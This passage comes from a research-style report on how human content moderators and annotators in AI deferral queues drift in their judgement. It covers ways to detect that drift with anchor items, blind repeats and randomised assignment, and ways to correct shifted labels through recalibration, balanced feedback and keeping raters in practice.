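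However, the experiment tested repeated exposure to the same headline, while moderators mostly see new posts of a familiar kind. All the headlines, including the filler, concerned corporate wrongdoing. If two weeks of such news had made people more tolerant of corporate wrongdoing in general, their ratings of the new headlines would have fallen too, and the comparison would not have shown the change. The experiment may therefore provide little evidence about the broader desensitisation that moderators describe.

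Surveys of the public provide some evidence of that broader effect. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two nationwide surveys in which people who were frequently exposed to hate speech were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. Barr's summary of a 2025 study by Meerson, Koban and Matthes reports that internet users who saw more incivility were less supportive of moderating it, but that support for action against threats and intolerance stayed high however often users saw them.

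If moderators respond like these users, they would first become lenient toward posts that are rude but not threatening. But people who don't mind incivility may choose to spend more time where it is common. The users who often saw uncivil or threatening content were also more likely to confront offenders directly, which looks more like sensitisation.

### Belief in repeated false claims

People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Former moderators have told journalists that the conspiracy theories they reviewed gradually made them doubt parts of Holocaust history. Lin, Savio and colleagues tested in a controlled setting whether repetition affects moderators, in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024).

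In the first experiment, 199 TaskUs moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their working day. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

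The increase was about the same for true and false headlines. In signal detection terms, repetition seems to have lowered the moderators' threshold for believing a headline without making them worse at telling true from false. Among claims she had seen before, a moderator with this bias would miss slightly more false ones and wrongly flag slightly fewer true ones.

Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy with 239 other moderators. On first seeing the headlines, some moderators rated how interesting each one was, as before, while the rest rated how accurate it was. Among those who rated interest, repetition raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. Rating accuracy first reduced this effect by 0.15 points (interval 0.02 to 0.28), enough to cancel it. The remedy also worked in larger samples of the general public in India and the Philippines.

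A moderator who checks posts for misinformation has to think about accuracy, which may protect her from coming to believe false claims she sees repeatedly. The risk may be greater for colleagues who see the same claims while checking for something else, such as spam or harassment. A general warning is probably not enough to prevent this. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the effect was about as large in studies that warned participants that some statements might be false as in studies that did not.

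Both experiments with moderators measured belief within a single session, not decisions about whether to remove a post. The text-message experiment suggests that the effect can build up over two weeks, at least among the public. On average, participants rated the truth of repeated false headlines at 51.1 out of 100, compared with 47.3 for new ones. They too had rated how interesting each headline was when it arrived.

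Deferral might reduce this kind of exposure. Platforms already use databases to recognise copies of known harmful images, and a model that has learned a common false claim may handle further copies without human review. Moderators would then see mainly new claims and reworded versions of old ones. The experiments repeated headlines word for word, so they don't show how much more believable a reworded claim becomes to a moderator who has seen earlier versions.

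## How to tell drift from a harder queue

A team cannot tell drift from a change in the cases by looking at totals from a deferred queue. To detect drift, it has to give annotators the same cases again, or compare annotators whom it has randomly assigned to different queues. Educational testing, airport security and breast screening already use test cases to check people's judgement. The main obstacle is the number of cases needed, so it can take months to show that one annotator's sensitivity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70.

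### Why queue totals are not enough

Texas runs a real deferred queue for its school tests. A scoring engine marks nearly ten million written answers, and people mark just over a quarter of them. Some answers go to people because the engine's confidence is low, and about 10% go to people at random. The scorers do not see the engine's score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives these averages for 16 short-answer questions:

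| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people gave the same score | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Weighted kappa between two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Engine matched the final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |

Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Both columns cover the same testing season, so drift over time cannot explain the gap. But a manager who compared last year's figure for all answers with this year's figure for the queue would see kappa drop by 0.13 and might conclude that the scorers had become careless. The overturn rate, the share of the machine's labels that people change, would rise from 12.9% to 27.5%.

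The mix of right and wrong answers also changed, but the direction depended on the question. On a one-point question for sixth-graders, human scorers gave the point to 65% of answers in the random sample and 30% of the low-confidence ones. On a similar question for third-graders, the share rose from 45% to 53%. Neither change shows that scorers had moved their thresholds.

Steady figures can be just as misleading. If engineers lower the confidence cut-off for automatic labels, the easiest deferred cases leave the queue, and annotators could improve while their measured accuracy stays the same. If engineers raise it, easier cases enter the queue and could hide a decline in annotators' performance.

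The team's membership may change too. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* gives higher numbers but also implies a cut of about two-thirds. Suppose half the scorers are right 85% of the time and the other half 75%. If the state kept only scorers from the better half, average accuracy would rise from 80% to 85% without anyone improving. Managers therefore need to track each person's accuracy as well as the team's.

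### Anchor items

Experts agree on a label for each anchor item, and annotators judge it during their normal work without knowing it is a test. Companies that score school tests call such items "validity responses". Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* explains that having two people score an answer measures only their consistency, whereas experts' scores provide an outside check on accuracy.

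The anchors must include harmless posts as well as violations. Suppose an annotator's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and her specificity was 0.90 before the fall. If her specificity has risen to about 0.945, her d′ is still 2.1 and she has only become stricter about what counts as a violation. If her specificity has fallen to about 0.83, her criterion has not moved and her d′ has dropped from 2.1 to 1.5.

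The source of the anchors determines what they can test. Borderline posts from the queue test an annotator's judgement on her current work. Clear posts like those the model now handles test whether she has lost unaided skill she no longer uses. If she also states probabilities, anchors can test her calibration, but only when their base rate of violations matches the queue's. If half the anchors were violations, an annotator who is well calibrated on a queue with 17% violations would seem to give probabilities that are too low.

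Anchors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If an annotator judges 1,000 posts a day and 30 of them are anchors, making every anchor a violation would raise the share of violations she sees from 17% to 19.5%. Matching the anchors to the queue's violation rate would avoid this, but only about five anchors a day would then be violations. Telling her the answers would train her, which may be useful but would make the next measurement harder to interpret.

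A policy change can make an anchor's label wrong, so the team has to relabel or retire the affected items. Requiring experts to agree on every label tends to exclude disputed posts, which may make up much of a deferred queue. The anchors would then be easier than the real work.

### Test images in airports and breast screening

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

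Screeners' hit rates on the inserted images predicted how well they did when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate, the odds of catching the item rose by nearly half.

The images were less useful for detecting change. The average hit rate rose to about 90%, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, which may have been too few to prevent this. Some images also look artificial. The system recorded hits but no usable false alarm rate, so either a looser threshold or a higher d′ could have produced the rise.

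Breast screening uses separate test sets instead of hidden items. Britain's PERFORMS scheme gives readers sets of 60 difficult cases, of which about 35% are typically cancers. Among 452 readers in England, those who found more cancers in the test sets also tended to find more in real screening between 2013 and 2016, but the correlation was only 0.18. The 56 readers with an unusually poor test result found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others.

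Chance probably accounts for part of the weak correlation. A reader who examined 4,500 women would expect to find about 35 cancers, and luck could easily change that number by six. Readers also know they are taking a test and that cancers are far more common in the test than in the clinic. A separate test set is therefore a poor way to measure the threshold people use at work, though it may still reveal a large loss of skill. The wider evidence on whether test results reflect clinical performance is inconsistent, according to *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*.

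### How many anchors a team needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 by comparing two independent samples of positive anchors, one early and one late. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each sample then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

positive anchors. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a fall half as large needs nearly four times as many anchors.

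| Fall in sensitivity | Positive anchors in each sample | One annotator, 5 a day | Team of 20, 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.60 | 78 | 16 days | 1 day |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 290 | 58 days | 3 days |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 1,090 | 218 days | 11 days |

One annotator needs 58 working days, almost three months, for the baseline and the same again for the comparison. With 50 positive anchors in each sample, the team could reliably detect a fall from 0.80 only if it reached about 0.55. Calibration is even harder to check, because each level of stated probability needs its own anchors. If an annotator rated 100 anchors "70% likely" and 70 were violations, her true rate at that level could still be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

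A team can collect enough answers within days, but the team's average may not show changes in individuals. If half of the annotators became ten points more sensitive and the other half ten points less, the average would stay the same. The table also assumes that the answers are independent. If all 20 annotators judged the same 15 posts, one or two unusual posts could distort the result.

Using the same anchors in both periods can reduce the number needed. Suppose an annotator gets 15% of the positive anchors right the first time and wrong the second, and 5% wrong and then right. Her sensitivity has fallen by ten points, and about 155 positive anchors would be enough to detect the drop. But she may remember the anchors from the first period.

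Airports face the same problem when they assess individual screeners. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, adequate for comparing groups, took between 93 and 189 images per screener, depending on the half-year. Reaching 0.9, preferable for decisions about individuals, took between 357 and 728. The average screener saw 345 images in six months. These figures describe differences between people, not changes within one person, but they suggest that a month of anchors is rarely enough to judge an individual.

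Testing many annotators also creates false alarms. A manager who tested 100 annotators at the 5% significance level would expect about five to be flagged as having changed even if none had. A flagged result is therefore better used as a reason to collect more evidence than as proof of drift.

### Repeating old cases

A team can also return posts to an annotator months after she first judged them, without telling her. If she marks fewer of them as violations than before, her standard has probably moved. If she changes her mind equally often in both directions, she is inconsistent but has not become stricter or looser overall. These blind repeats don't need expert labels, so they are useful for disputed posts. Without true labels, though, the team can't tell a change in threshold from a change in d′, or know whether her new answers are better.

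Educational testing uses a similar method for groups of scorers. In NAEP, the national assessment of American students, current scorers re-mark answers from earlier years. *t statistics*, published in 2009 by NCES, the US education statistics agency, describes the rule at that time. Supervisors divided the average difference between the old and new scores by its standard error. If the result fell outside −1.5 to 1.5, scoring stopped until the supervisors agreed on a remedy, usually discussing more answers with the scorers or retraining them. With large samples, about 15% of checks would stop scoring even if nothing had changed. The rule detects a shift in the programme's standard, but it does not track individual scorers, because the old and new scores may come from different people.

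Drift can be small in a large assessment programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes work by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. But final scores combine many judgements, so they can hide larger changes in how scorers mark a single trait.

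The choice of which cases to repeat can make scorers appear to drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which new scorers award a 1 to half of the papers and a 2 to the other half, whatever the original score. If the sample has equal numbers of old 1s and 2s, the average stays the same. If 90% of the papers originally received a 2, the average falls by 0.4 and the scorers look stricter. If 80% originally received a 1, the average rises by 0.3 and they look more lenient.

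An annotator who re-judges only posts she once marked as violations would create the same problem. Some were close calls, and she would clear a few on a second look even if her standard had not changed. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) points out that similar errors can arise when an engine scores every answer and other raters then score a selected sample, which is how a deferred queue works.

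The solution is to compare answers that had the same original score. Suppose that, during the original scoring, 20% of the answers given a 2 received a 1 from a second scorer. If 20% of such answers also receive a 1 from new scorers years later, there is no sign of drift. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, such tests raised false alarms about 2% of the time and detected 75 to 79% of real changes on average. A labelling team could adapt the method by showing annotators some posts again after a week and others after six months. The changes within a week would show how inconsistent each annotator normally is.

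If an annotator remembers a repeated post, she may repeat her old answer, which would hide drift. Old posts may also refer to events or jokes that she now understands differently, or fall under a policy that has changed. To show how she has changed since moving to a deferred queue, the repeats must include posts she judged before the move.

### Checking cases that the machine settled

A team can also mix in an unmarked random sample of posts that the model settled. If experts label the same posts, the team can check whether annotators can still judge cases they no longer see in their normal work. The team can also combine these results with those from the queue, using the correct weights, to estimate annotators' performance on the full stream. This estimate does not depend on where engineers set the cut-offs.

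Violations are scarce in such a sample. In the invented example of 10,000 posts, the model settled 9,000, of which 330 were violations. A 5% sample would contain 450 posts but only about 16 violations, so a team would need to sample about 7,900 posts to collect 290. Re-checking all 300 posts that the model removed would supply 290 violations, though most would be blatant. The annotators who work on the queue must do the checking, because a team learns little about them if separate quality staff do it, as at TikTok.

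Companies usually check such samples to test the classifier. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation that Facebook used to plan its review queues by replaying past posts under different settings. In one case study, people reviewed some of the high-severity content to validate the classifier's cut-off. As the share they reviewed grew, the simulated error in identifying violations fell. The company disguised the values on the graph, so only the direction of the effect is public. The replayed posts kept their original labels, so the simulation could not show what would happen if reviewers' standards changed.

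Such a change could move the cut-off even if the model stayed the same. Suppose engineers require reviewers to confirm at least 95% of automatic removals. In the invented example, reviewers who made no mistakes would confirm 290 of 300, or 97%. If reviewers began to demand more evidence and confirmed only 275, or 92%, engineers would raise the upper cut-off and send more posts to people. Anchor items in the validation sample could show that the change was in the reviewers rather than the model.

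### Random assignment and a later swap

None of these checks alone can show that the queue caused a change. Annotators might drift because of tiredness, a new manager or events in the news. To isolate the queue's effect, a team could randomly assign some annotators to the full stream and others to the deferred queue, give everyone the same hidden anchors, and swap the groups after three months.

Before the swap, a difference between the groups would reflect the queue's effect on their thresholds, d′ or calibration. The team could also use clear anchors to test annotators' unaided skill on cases that the model settles. After the swap, the team could see whether the effect lasts. If annotators return to the full stream and their d′ recovers within days, they may only have lacked easy cases for comparison. If it stays low for months, deskilling is more likely. A threshold that doesn't change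 is harder to interpret, because people can carry a threshold over from one mix of cases to the next, as people who judged skin lesions with feedback did.

The experiment needs enough people as well as enough anchors. Suppose annotators' true sensitivities vary with a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure) and each annotator judges 50 positive anchors. Detecting a 0.10 difference in average sensitivity between the groups before the swap would take about 16 annotators per group. Even with unlimited anchors, it would take about ten per group, because people differ in ability. Measuring everyone before the experiment would help account for those differences.

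Keeping the groups separate may be difficult. Makhijani and colleagues explain that ordinary A/B tests were hard to run at Facebook because each reviewer could work on several queues, so a change to one queue could affect others. Annotators would have to stay on their assigned queue and avoid discussing cases with the other group. Engineers would also have to keep the model fixed during the experiment, because retraining it would change the queue.

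Selective departures could undo the benefit of random assignment. If a run of hard cases led the weakest annotators to quit, the rest of the deferred group might look more skilled than the annotators on the full stream. Testing people as they leave would reduce this problem. A policy change would distort this comparison less than it distorts anchors or blind repeats used alone, because it would affect both groups at the same time. However, annotators who see more borderline posts might learn the new rule faster.

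No platform seems to have published such an experiment. Cost may be one reason, since in the invented example the model could have handled nine in ten of the posts that the full-stream group labelled.

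## How to correct shifted labels and keep raters in practice

A team can correct shifted labels or change the annotators' work so that their judgement shifts less. The best evidence for correcting labels comes from a field experiment with images of blood cells. Pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the abnormal cells, while pooled probabilities that the researchers had rescaled missed about 9%. Giving annotators extra cases with feedback can also reduce misses, but it usually increases false alarms. Rotation and scheduled work without AI might preserve annotators' skill, but hardly anyone has tested them.

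### When more votes make misses worse

Many teams have several people label each case and take the majority answer. This removes errors that people make independently, but not a shift they share. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using data from an earlier experiment in which students looked for blast cells in images of white blood cells. The students knew what share of the images in each block showed blast cells, but did not learn whether their answers were right.

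When 10% of the images showed blast cells, individual students missed 51.1% of those images. The researchers simulated a majority vote by drawing seven answers per image at random, and the vote missed even more. When between 25% and 75% of the images showed blast cells, voting reduced both misses and false alarms.

A vote among three people shows why. Suppose each has the same chance p of recognising a blast cell, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

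chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority is right 90% of the time if p is 0.8, but only 48.3% of the time if p is 0.489, as it was for the students. When p is below one half, adding voters increases the misses.

The loss could be much larger in a deferred queue. In the invented example of 10,000 posts, an annotator who kept her full-stream threshold caught only 19 of the queue's 170 violations. A vote among three annotators like her would catch about six.

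A vote can also fail when annotators are right more than half the time on average, because some posts are harder than others. Suppose each annotator would catch 80% of one half of the violations and 30% of the other half. An annotator working alone would miss 45% of all violations. A vote among seven such annotators would also miss about 45%, because it corrects nearly all the errors on the easier half but adds about as many on the harder half.

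### An experiment with balanced feedback

Epping and colleagues then tested two remedies on DiagnosUs, a medical-labelling app from Centaur Labs. Two of the researchers, Epping and Duhaime, list Centaur Labs as an affiliation.

The 290 participants looked for blast cells in contests with prizes of up to $30. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on these and competed on their scores. The other two-thirds simulated real work, with 20% blast cells and no feedback. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, which differed in whether the feedback images contained 20% or 50% blast cells and whether participants gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

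With 20% blast cells in the feedback images, individuals missed 35 to 40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images and wrongly marked 10 to 15% of the other cells as blasts. Participants who got balanced feedback missed fewer blast cells but wrongly marked more of the other cells. Balanced feedback also raised the share of blast cells across all the images they saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of a higher base rate.

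The researchers also pooled nine answers per image. In the 20% feedback groups, averaging probabilities led to fewer missed blast cells than counting yes-or-no votes. People who answer "45% likely" and "5% likely" would both vote no, but the 45% answer raises the average much more.

The base rate of 20% is close to the 17% in the invented deferred queue. However, the experiment only partly resembles a deferred queue, because no machine had removed the easy images and the participants were competing for prizes.

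### Recalibrating the probabilities

The second remedy rescales the probabilities after people have given them:

log-odds(new) = α × log-odds(old) + β

An α above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, and an α below 1 pulls them towards it. A positive β raises every probability. The annotator who moved to the deferred queue but still assumed that 5% of posts were violations needs a correction of α = 1 and β = 1.36, which changes an answer of 21% to 51%.

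A team can calculate β from the two base rates only if the annotator and the model use independent evidence. In the earlier example, when the model had already used the hostile phrase, the true probability was 24%, so β should have been only about 0.15. Estimating α and β from anchor items drawn from the queue is safer because those estimates account for any overlap in the evidence.

Epping and colleagues first estimated separate values for each participant. In the group with 20% blast cells in its feedback, this raised misses to about 58% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. They suggest that individual recalibration can be unstable when each person has judged few images with known answers, and that it can overcorrect when positives are rare.

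Most of the rise may result from accurate probabilities. When blast cells are rare and the evidence is weak, the true probability is often below 50% even for an image that shows a blast cell. The participants' original error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. At a 20% base rate, someone with that d′ who made as few errors as possible would miss about 58% of blast cells and wrongly mark about 5% of the others, which is close to the recalibrated result. Total errors fell from roughly 17% of images to 14%. A team that cares more about misses could count an image as positive at a lower probability, such as 20% instead of 50%.

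When the researchers averaged nine of these corrected probabilities, the resulting labels were much too low. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, about 75% showed blast cells. If nine people each notice weak signs of a blast cell, their combined evidence can be strong, but the average of their answers cannot be higher than the highest one.

Recalibrating the pooled labels fixed most of this. For example, with invented values of α = 3 and β = 3, a pooled label of 35% becomes 76% and one of 10% becomes 3%. In the experiment, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms were about 3%. The researchers used this correction in addition to the individual recalibration, so the results do not show whether the individual step was necessary. The pooled correction also needed several answers per image, since misses fell sharply as the number of answers grew.

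These figures depend on only 150 different blast-cell images. The published uncertainty intervals come from 100 random redraws of the existing answers, so they probably understate how much the result would vary with new participants or images.

Recalibration changes the probabilities but not their order, so it cannot restore a lower d′ in an annotator who has become worse at telling violations from harmless posts. Recalibration also depends on the anchors' base rate. If half the anchors are violations but only 17% of the queue is, the estimated β will be too high by about 1.59, and a post with a 17% chance of being a violation will get a label of 50%.

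### How shifted labels change the next queue

Models trained on shifted labels learn much of the shift. Epping and colleagues trained neural networks on each set of pooled labels and tested them on held-out images. Networks trained on yes-or-no votes from the 20% feedback group missed 24% of blast cells, compared with 28% for the votes themselves. In that group, the networks trained on recalibrated pooled labels missed the fewest. But every network's probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels it was trained on, so a team might have to recalibrate the model as well.

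In a deferral system, the model also selects the cases for the next queue. If strict annotators again miss 151 of 170 violations and engineers add the queue's labels to the training data, the retrained model learns that posts like those 151 are harmless and gives them lower scores. Some fall below the lower cut-off, and the system clears them without review. The next queue then contains fewer violations, which would make annotators stricter still if they get feedback on each case. Without feedback, they might instead widen their idea of a violation, which would counteract this cycle.

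Even without retraining, strict reviewers could lead engineers to raise the lower cut-off as well as the upper one. If the reviewers found only 20 of the 40 violations among the 8,700 cleared posts, engineers might decide that the model could safely clear more. Annotators would then stop seeing the mildest posts now in their queue.

Nobody seems to have measured this whole loop in a labelling team, but researchers have studied parts of it. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr and Samadi, 2024) describes a loop in which people make decisions after seeing a model's recommendations, and those decisions train the next model. The researchers tested people on knapsack problems, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, so there is a provably best answer. People improved on the recommendations of many of the models. From these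 results, the researchers estimated that the loop would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. Paying people for better decisions had no detectable benefit.

The estimate suggests that retraining on imperfect human decisions need not make a system steadily worse. But the researchers extrapolated it from experimental data, and their participants saw recommendations, while annotators on a deferred queue may not.

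*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines a system that adds both human labels and the model's own labels to the training data in each round. Retraining made the model more accurate but also more biased. The people in that system label a random sample of all incoming cases, and their standards never change. A deferral system is riskier because its annotators label only the cases the model selects, and their standards may drift. Having them label a random sample of all incoming cases would solve the selection problem but not the drift.

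### Extra cases with known answers

A team can add cases that change how common annotators expect violations to be, instead of correcting labels afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of 250 searches. When the researchers scattered another 50 searches among them, all with a T and followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare.

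The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the extra ones. In a later experiment, 81 people searched for either a T or an O, and one of the two made up 80% of the targets in the extra searches. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Old hate speech posts might therefore do little to help annotators notice a new kind of scam. The extra searches helped even without feedback, which suggests they worked mainly by making the target seem more common.

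Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, hoped that extra cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. Their participants searched noisy images for a letter or for a blurred disc that resembled a tumour. Targets were present in 4% of the images. Either two people searched each image, or one person searched a set in which extra images with targets raised the base rate to 44%. The people who searched alone had a looser threshold, but Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in d′ and advised against a clinical trial.

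The extra cases can add more time than their number suggests. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when the base rate was 44%, compared with 13.5 seconds at 4%. Only 14 people did the initial searches, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The table compares the amount of extra work in four experiments. The first is a 2007 baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and others, which Chen and Howe describe.

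| Experiment | Base rate in the real cases | Extra cases per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening, 2007 | 2% | 400, half of them positive | Fewer misses, more false alarms, d′ about the same |
| Chen and Howe | 4% | 714, all positive | Looser threshold, no convincing gain in d′ |
| Becker and colleagues | 10% | 200, all positive | Fewer misses, no clear change in false alarms |
| Epping and colleagues | 20% | 500, half of them positive | Fewer misses and more false alarms than with 20% positive |

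For every 1,000 deferred posts, annotators would have to judge between 200 and 714 additional ones, and experts would have to supply the answers. The benefit could be smaller in a queue where 17% of posts are violations than in the experiments, where targets were much rarer. The team would probably also have to keep adding cases. According to Chen and Howe, earlier search experiments found that the effect of a block with many targets wore off within a few dozen trials, although shifts on DiagnosUs lasted through the next 80 images.

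Practice sets with many positives can also push raters too far toward positive labels. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that after radiologists worked through a training set with immediate feedback, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher on the next set, but their specificity was 18.5% lower. A threshold-independent measure of overall accuracy fell by 5.4%. The second set contained different mammograms, so the training may not have caused all of these changes.

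### A balanced mix or the true base rate

A team that wants fewer misses may show annotators an even mix of violations and acceptable posts, while a team that wants accurate probabilities should teach them the queue's true base rate. An annotator cannot fully learn both rates. If she comes to believe that half of the posts are violations, she will say "50% likely" about a post that has a 17% chance of being one.

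Her yes-or-no answers would change too. Suppose she has a d′ of 1.5, treats both kinds of error as equally bad and adapts perfectly to whatever mix she learns:

| Base rate she has learned | Violations missed, out of 170 | Harmless posts wrongly marked, out of 830 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (the queue) | 106 | 29 |
| 50% (a balanced mix) | 39 | 188 |

The balanced mix produces 227 errors instead of 135. It is still the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be true of threats but not of clickbait. Real annotators usually adjust less than this calculation assumes, so the difference in errors would be smaller.

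The choice of mix matters more when people get feedback on every case, because their thresholds then follow the base rate more closely. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which misleading feedback made people more willing to answer "yes". In one, researchers told people that some of their correct "no" answers were misses, and in another they exaggerated the number of misses in a mammography task. An employer would have to deceive its staff to do the same, but deception may not be necessary. Chen and Howe told participants why they had added the extra images, and the participants' thresholds still seemed to shift.

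Teams usually use the same anchor items to give annotators feedback and to measure their performance, but Epping and colleagues suggest using a separate set for each. The feedback set would have a mix chosen to counter the annotators' bias, and the measurement set would have the queue's true base rate. If annotators gave probabilities, the team could also use the measurement set to recalibrate those probabilities, and so have fewer misses as well as accurate probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a deferred queue. It also offers little to a team that collects only one yes-or-no answer per post, which would have to choose the feedback mix based on how bad it considers each kind of error.

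### Mixing settled cases back in

Balanced feedback adds more violations, but it does not necessarily restore the clear cases the model has removed. A team could restore them by sending annotators some of the posts the model has already decided. These posts might remind annotators what ordinary content looks like and keep them familiar with rules they would otherwise rarely apply.

Adding 100 settled posts to every 1,000 deferred ones would give annotators 10% more posts to judge, though the clear ones should be quick. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 settled posts would contain only about four violations, lowering the share of violations in the annotators' work from 17% to 16%. Choosing 17 posts that the model removed and 83 that it cleared would keep the share at 17%. The random sample gives annotators less useful practice on blatant violations, but it gives engineers human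 labels from outside the queue for retraining.

Interviews with radiologists lend some support to mixing in clear negatives. In *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, radiologists stressed the importance of finding a cancer among a wide range of normal appearances, and one said that formal teaching does not normally cover how to read normal cases. They often trained on sets with many cancers, which leave out much of the range of normal appearances.

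However, mixing is still only a proposal for annotators on a deferred queue. The rough comparison between DeepMind's groups of raters showed no sign that people became less accurate as soon as they lost the easy sentences. Any benefit from mixing may therefore take months to appear, or be limited to recruits who have never worked on the full stream.

### Moving people or moving cases

Rotation would give annotators more varied practice and a break from hard cases. An annotator who spent one day in five on the full stream would judge 250 full-stream posts for every 1,000 deferred ones. The model could have settled about 225 of those 250, so rotation would add more than twice as much work as mixing in 100 settled posts.

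Rotating a rater between the deferred queue and the full stream might also shift her threshold. People judging skin lesions carried their threshold over from one mix of cases to the next. If she did the same, feedback on the full stream could leave her too strict when she returned to the queue. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of rotation.

Software can move cases away from an annotator when her accuracy falls. In the system built by Mou and colleagues, the rule for deferring cases to a person depends partly on whether that person's recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, mainly with simulated people. For the X-rays, they simulated a radiologist whose accuracy changed over a working week.

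This approach adds no cases to the queue, but someone has to check the annotator's answers, and the model has to label posts it deferred because its confidence was low. If the model is right on 60% of deferred posts, it will mislabel about 40 of every 100. The switch is worthwhile only if the annotator's accuracy on those posts has fallen below 60%.

The system also gets no new data on an annotator while it sends her no cases. It keeps using her last observed result, so it could be slow to detect that she has recovered after a break. It may protect label accuracy, but it gives a struggling annotator less practice, which could make any loss of skill worse.

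### Scheduled work without AI

Doctors have proposed regular practice without AI to keep their skills from fading. In letters responding to the Polish colonoscopy study, Van de Sande and colleagues recommended scheduled "AI-off" periods, in routine work or on simulators, and separate checks of performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommended similar sessions for trainees. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called for trials to establish whether the loss of skill is real before anyone develops ways to counter it.

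Little evidence supports these proposals. Sánchez found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI. The Norwegian trial showed no clear change. Neither study tested whether practice without AI preserves skill.

Many practitioners nevertheless support practice without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists who carry out procedures on the lungs and airways. They found that 84% supported training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules that included a minimum number of unaided procedures. AI was still uncommon in the field, and the survey measured opinions, not skill.

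European guidance on AI in endoscopy is more cautious. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, lists six agreed statements. They call for basic skill in standard procedures, training not to rely exclusively on AI, and monitoring of detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced. None requires sessions without AI, although Kopylov had co-signed the letter recommending them for trainees.

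In labelling, working "without AI" means different things with different tools. An annotator who sees suggested labels could work with them hidden for part of the day, without adding any posts to her workload. An annotator who sees no suggestions already judges every deferred post unaided, but she gets no practice on the posts that the filter settles. She would have to work on the full stream from time to time, though less often than in rotation. Doing so one day in 20 would add about 53 full-stream posts for every 1,000 deferred ones, and the filter could have settled about 47 of the 53.

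A day spent labelling random posts from the full stream might include few that test rarely used rules. If annotators forget rules more easily than they lose basic judgement, as the airline pilots' results suggest, labelling posts chosen to test those rules could be more useful than labelling the same number of random posts.
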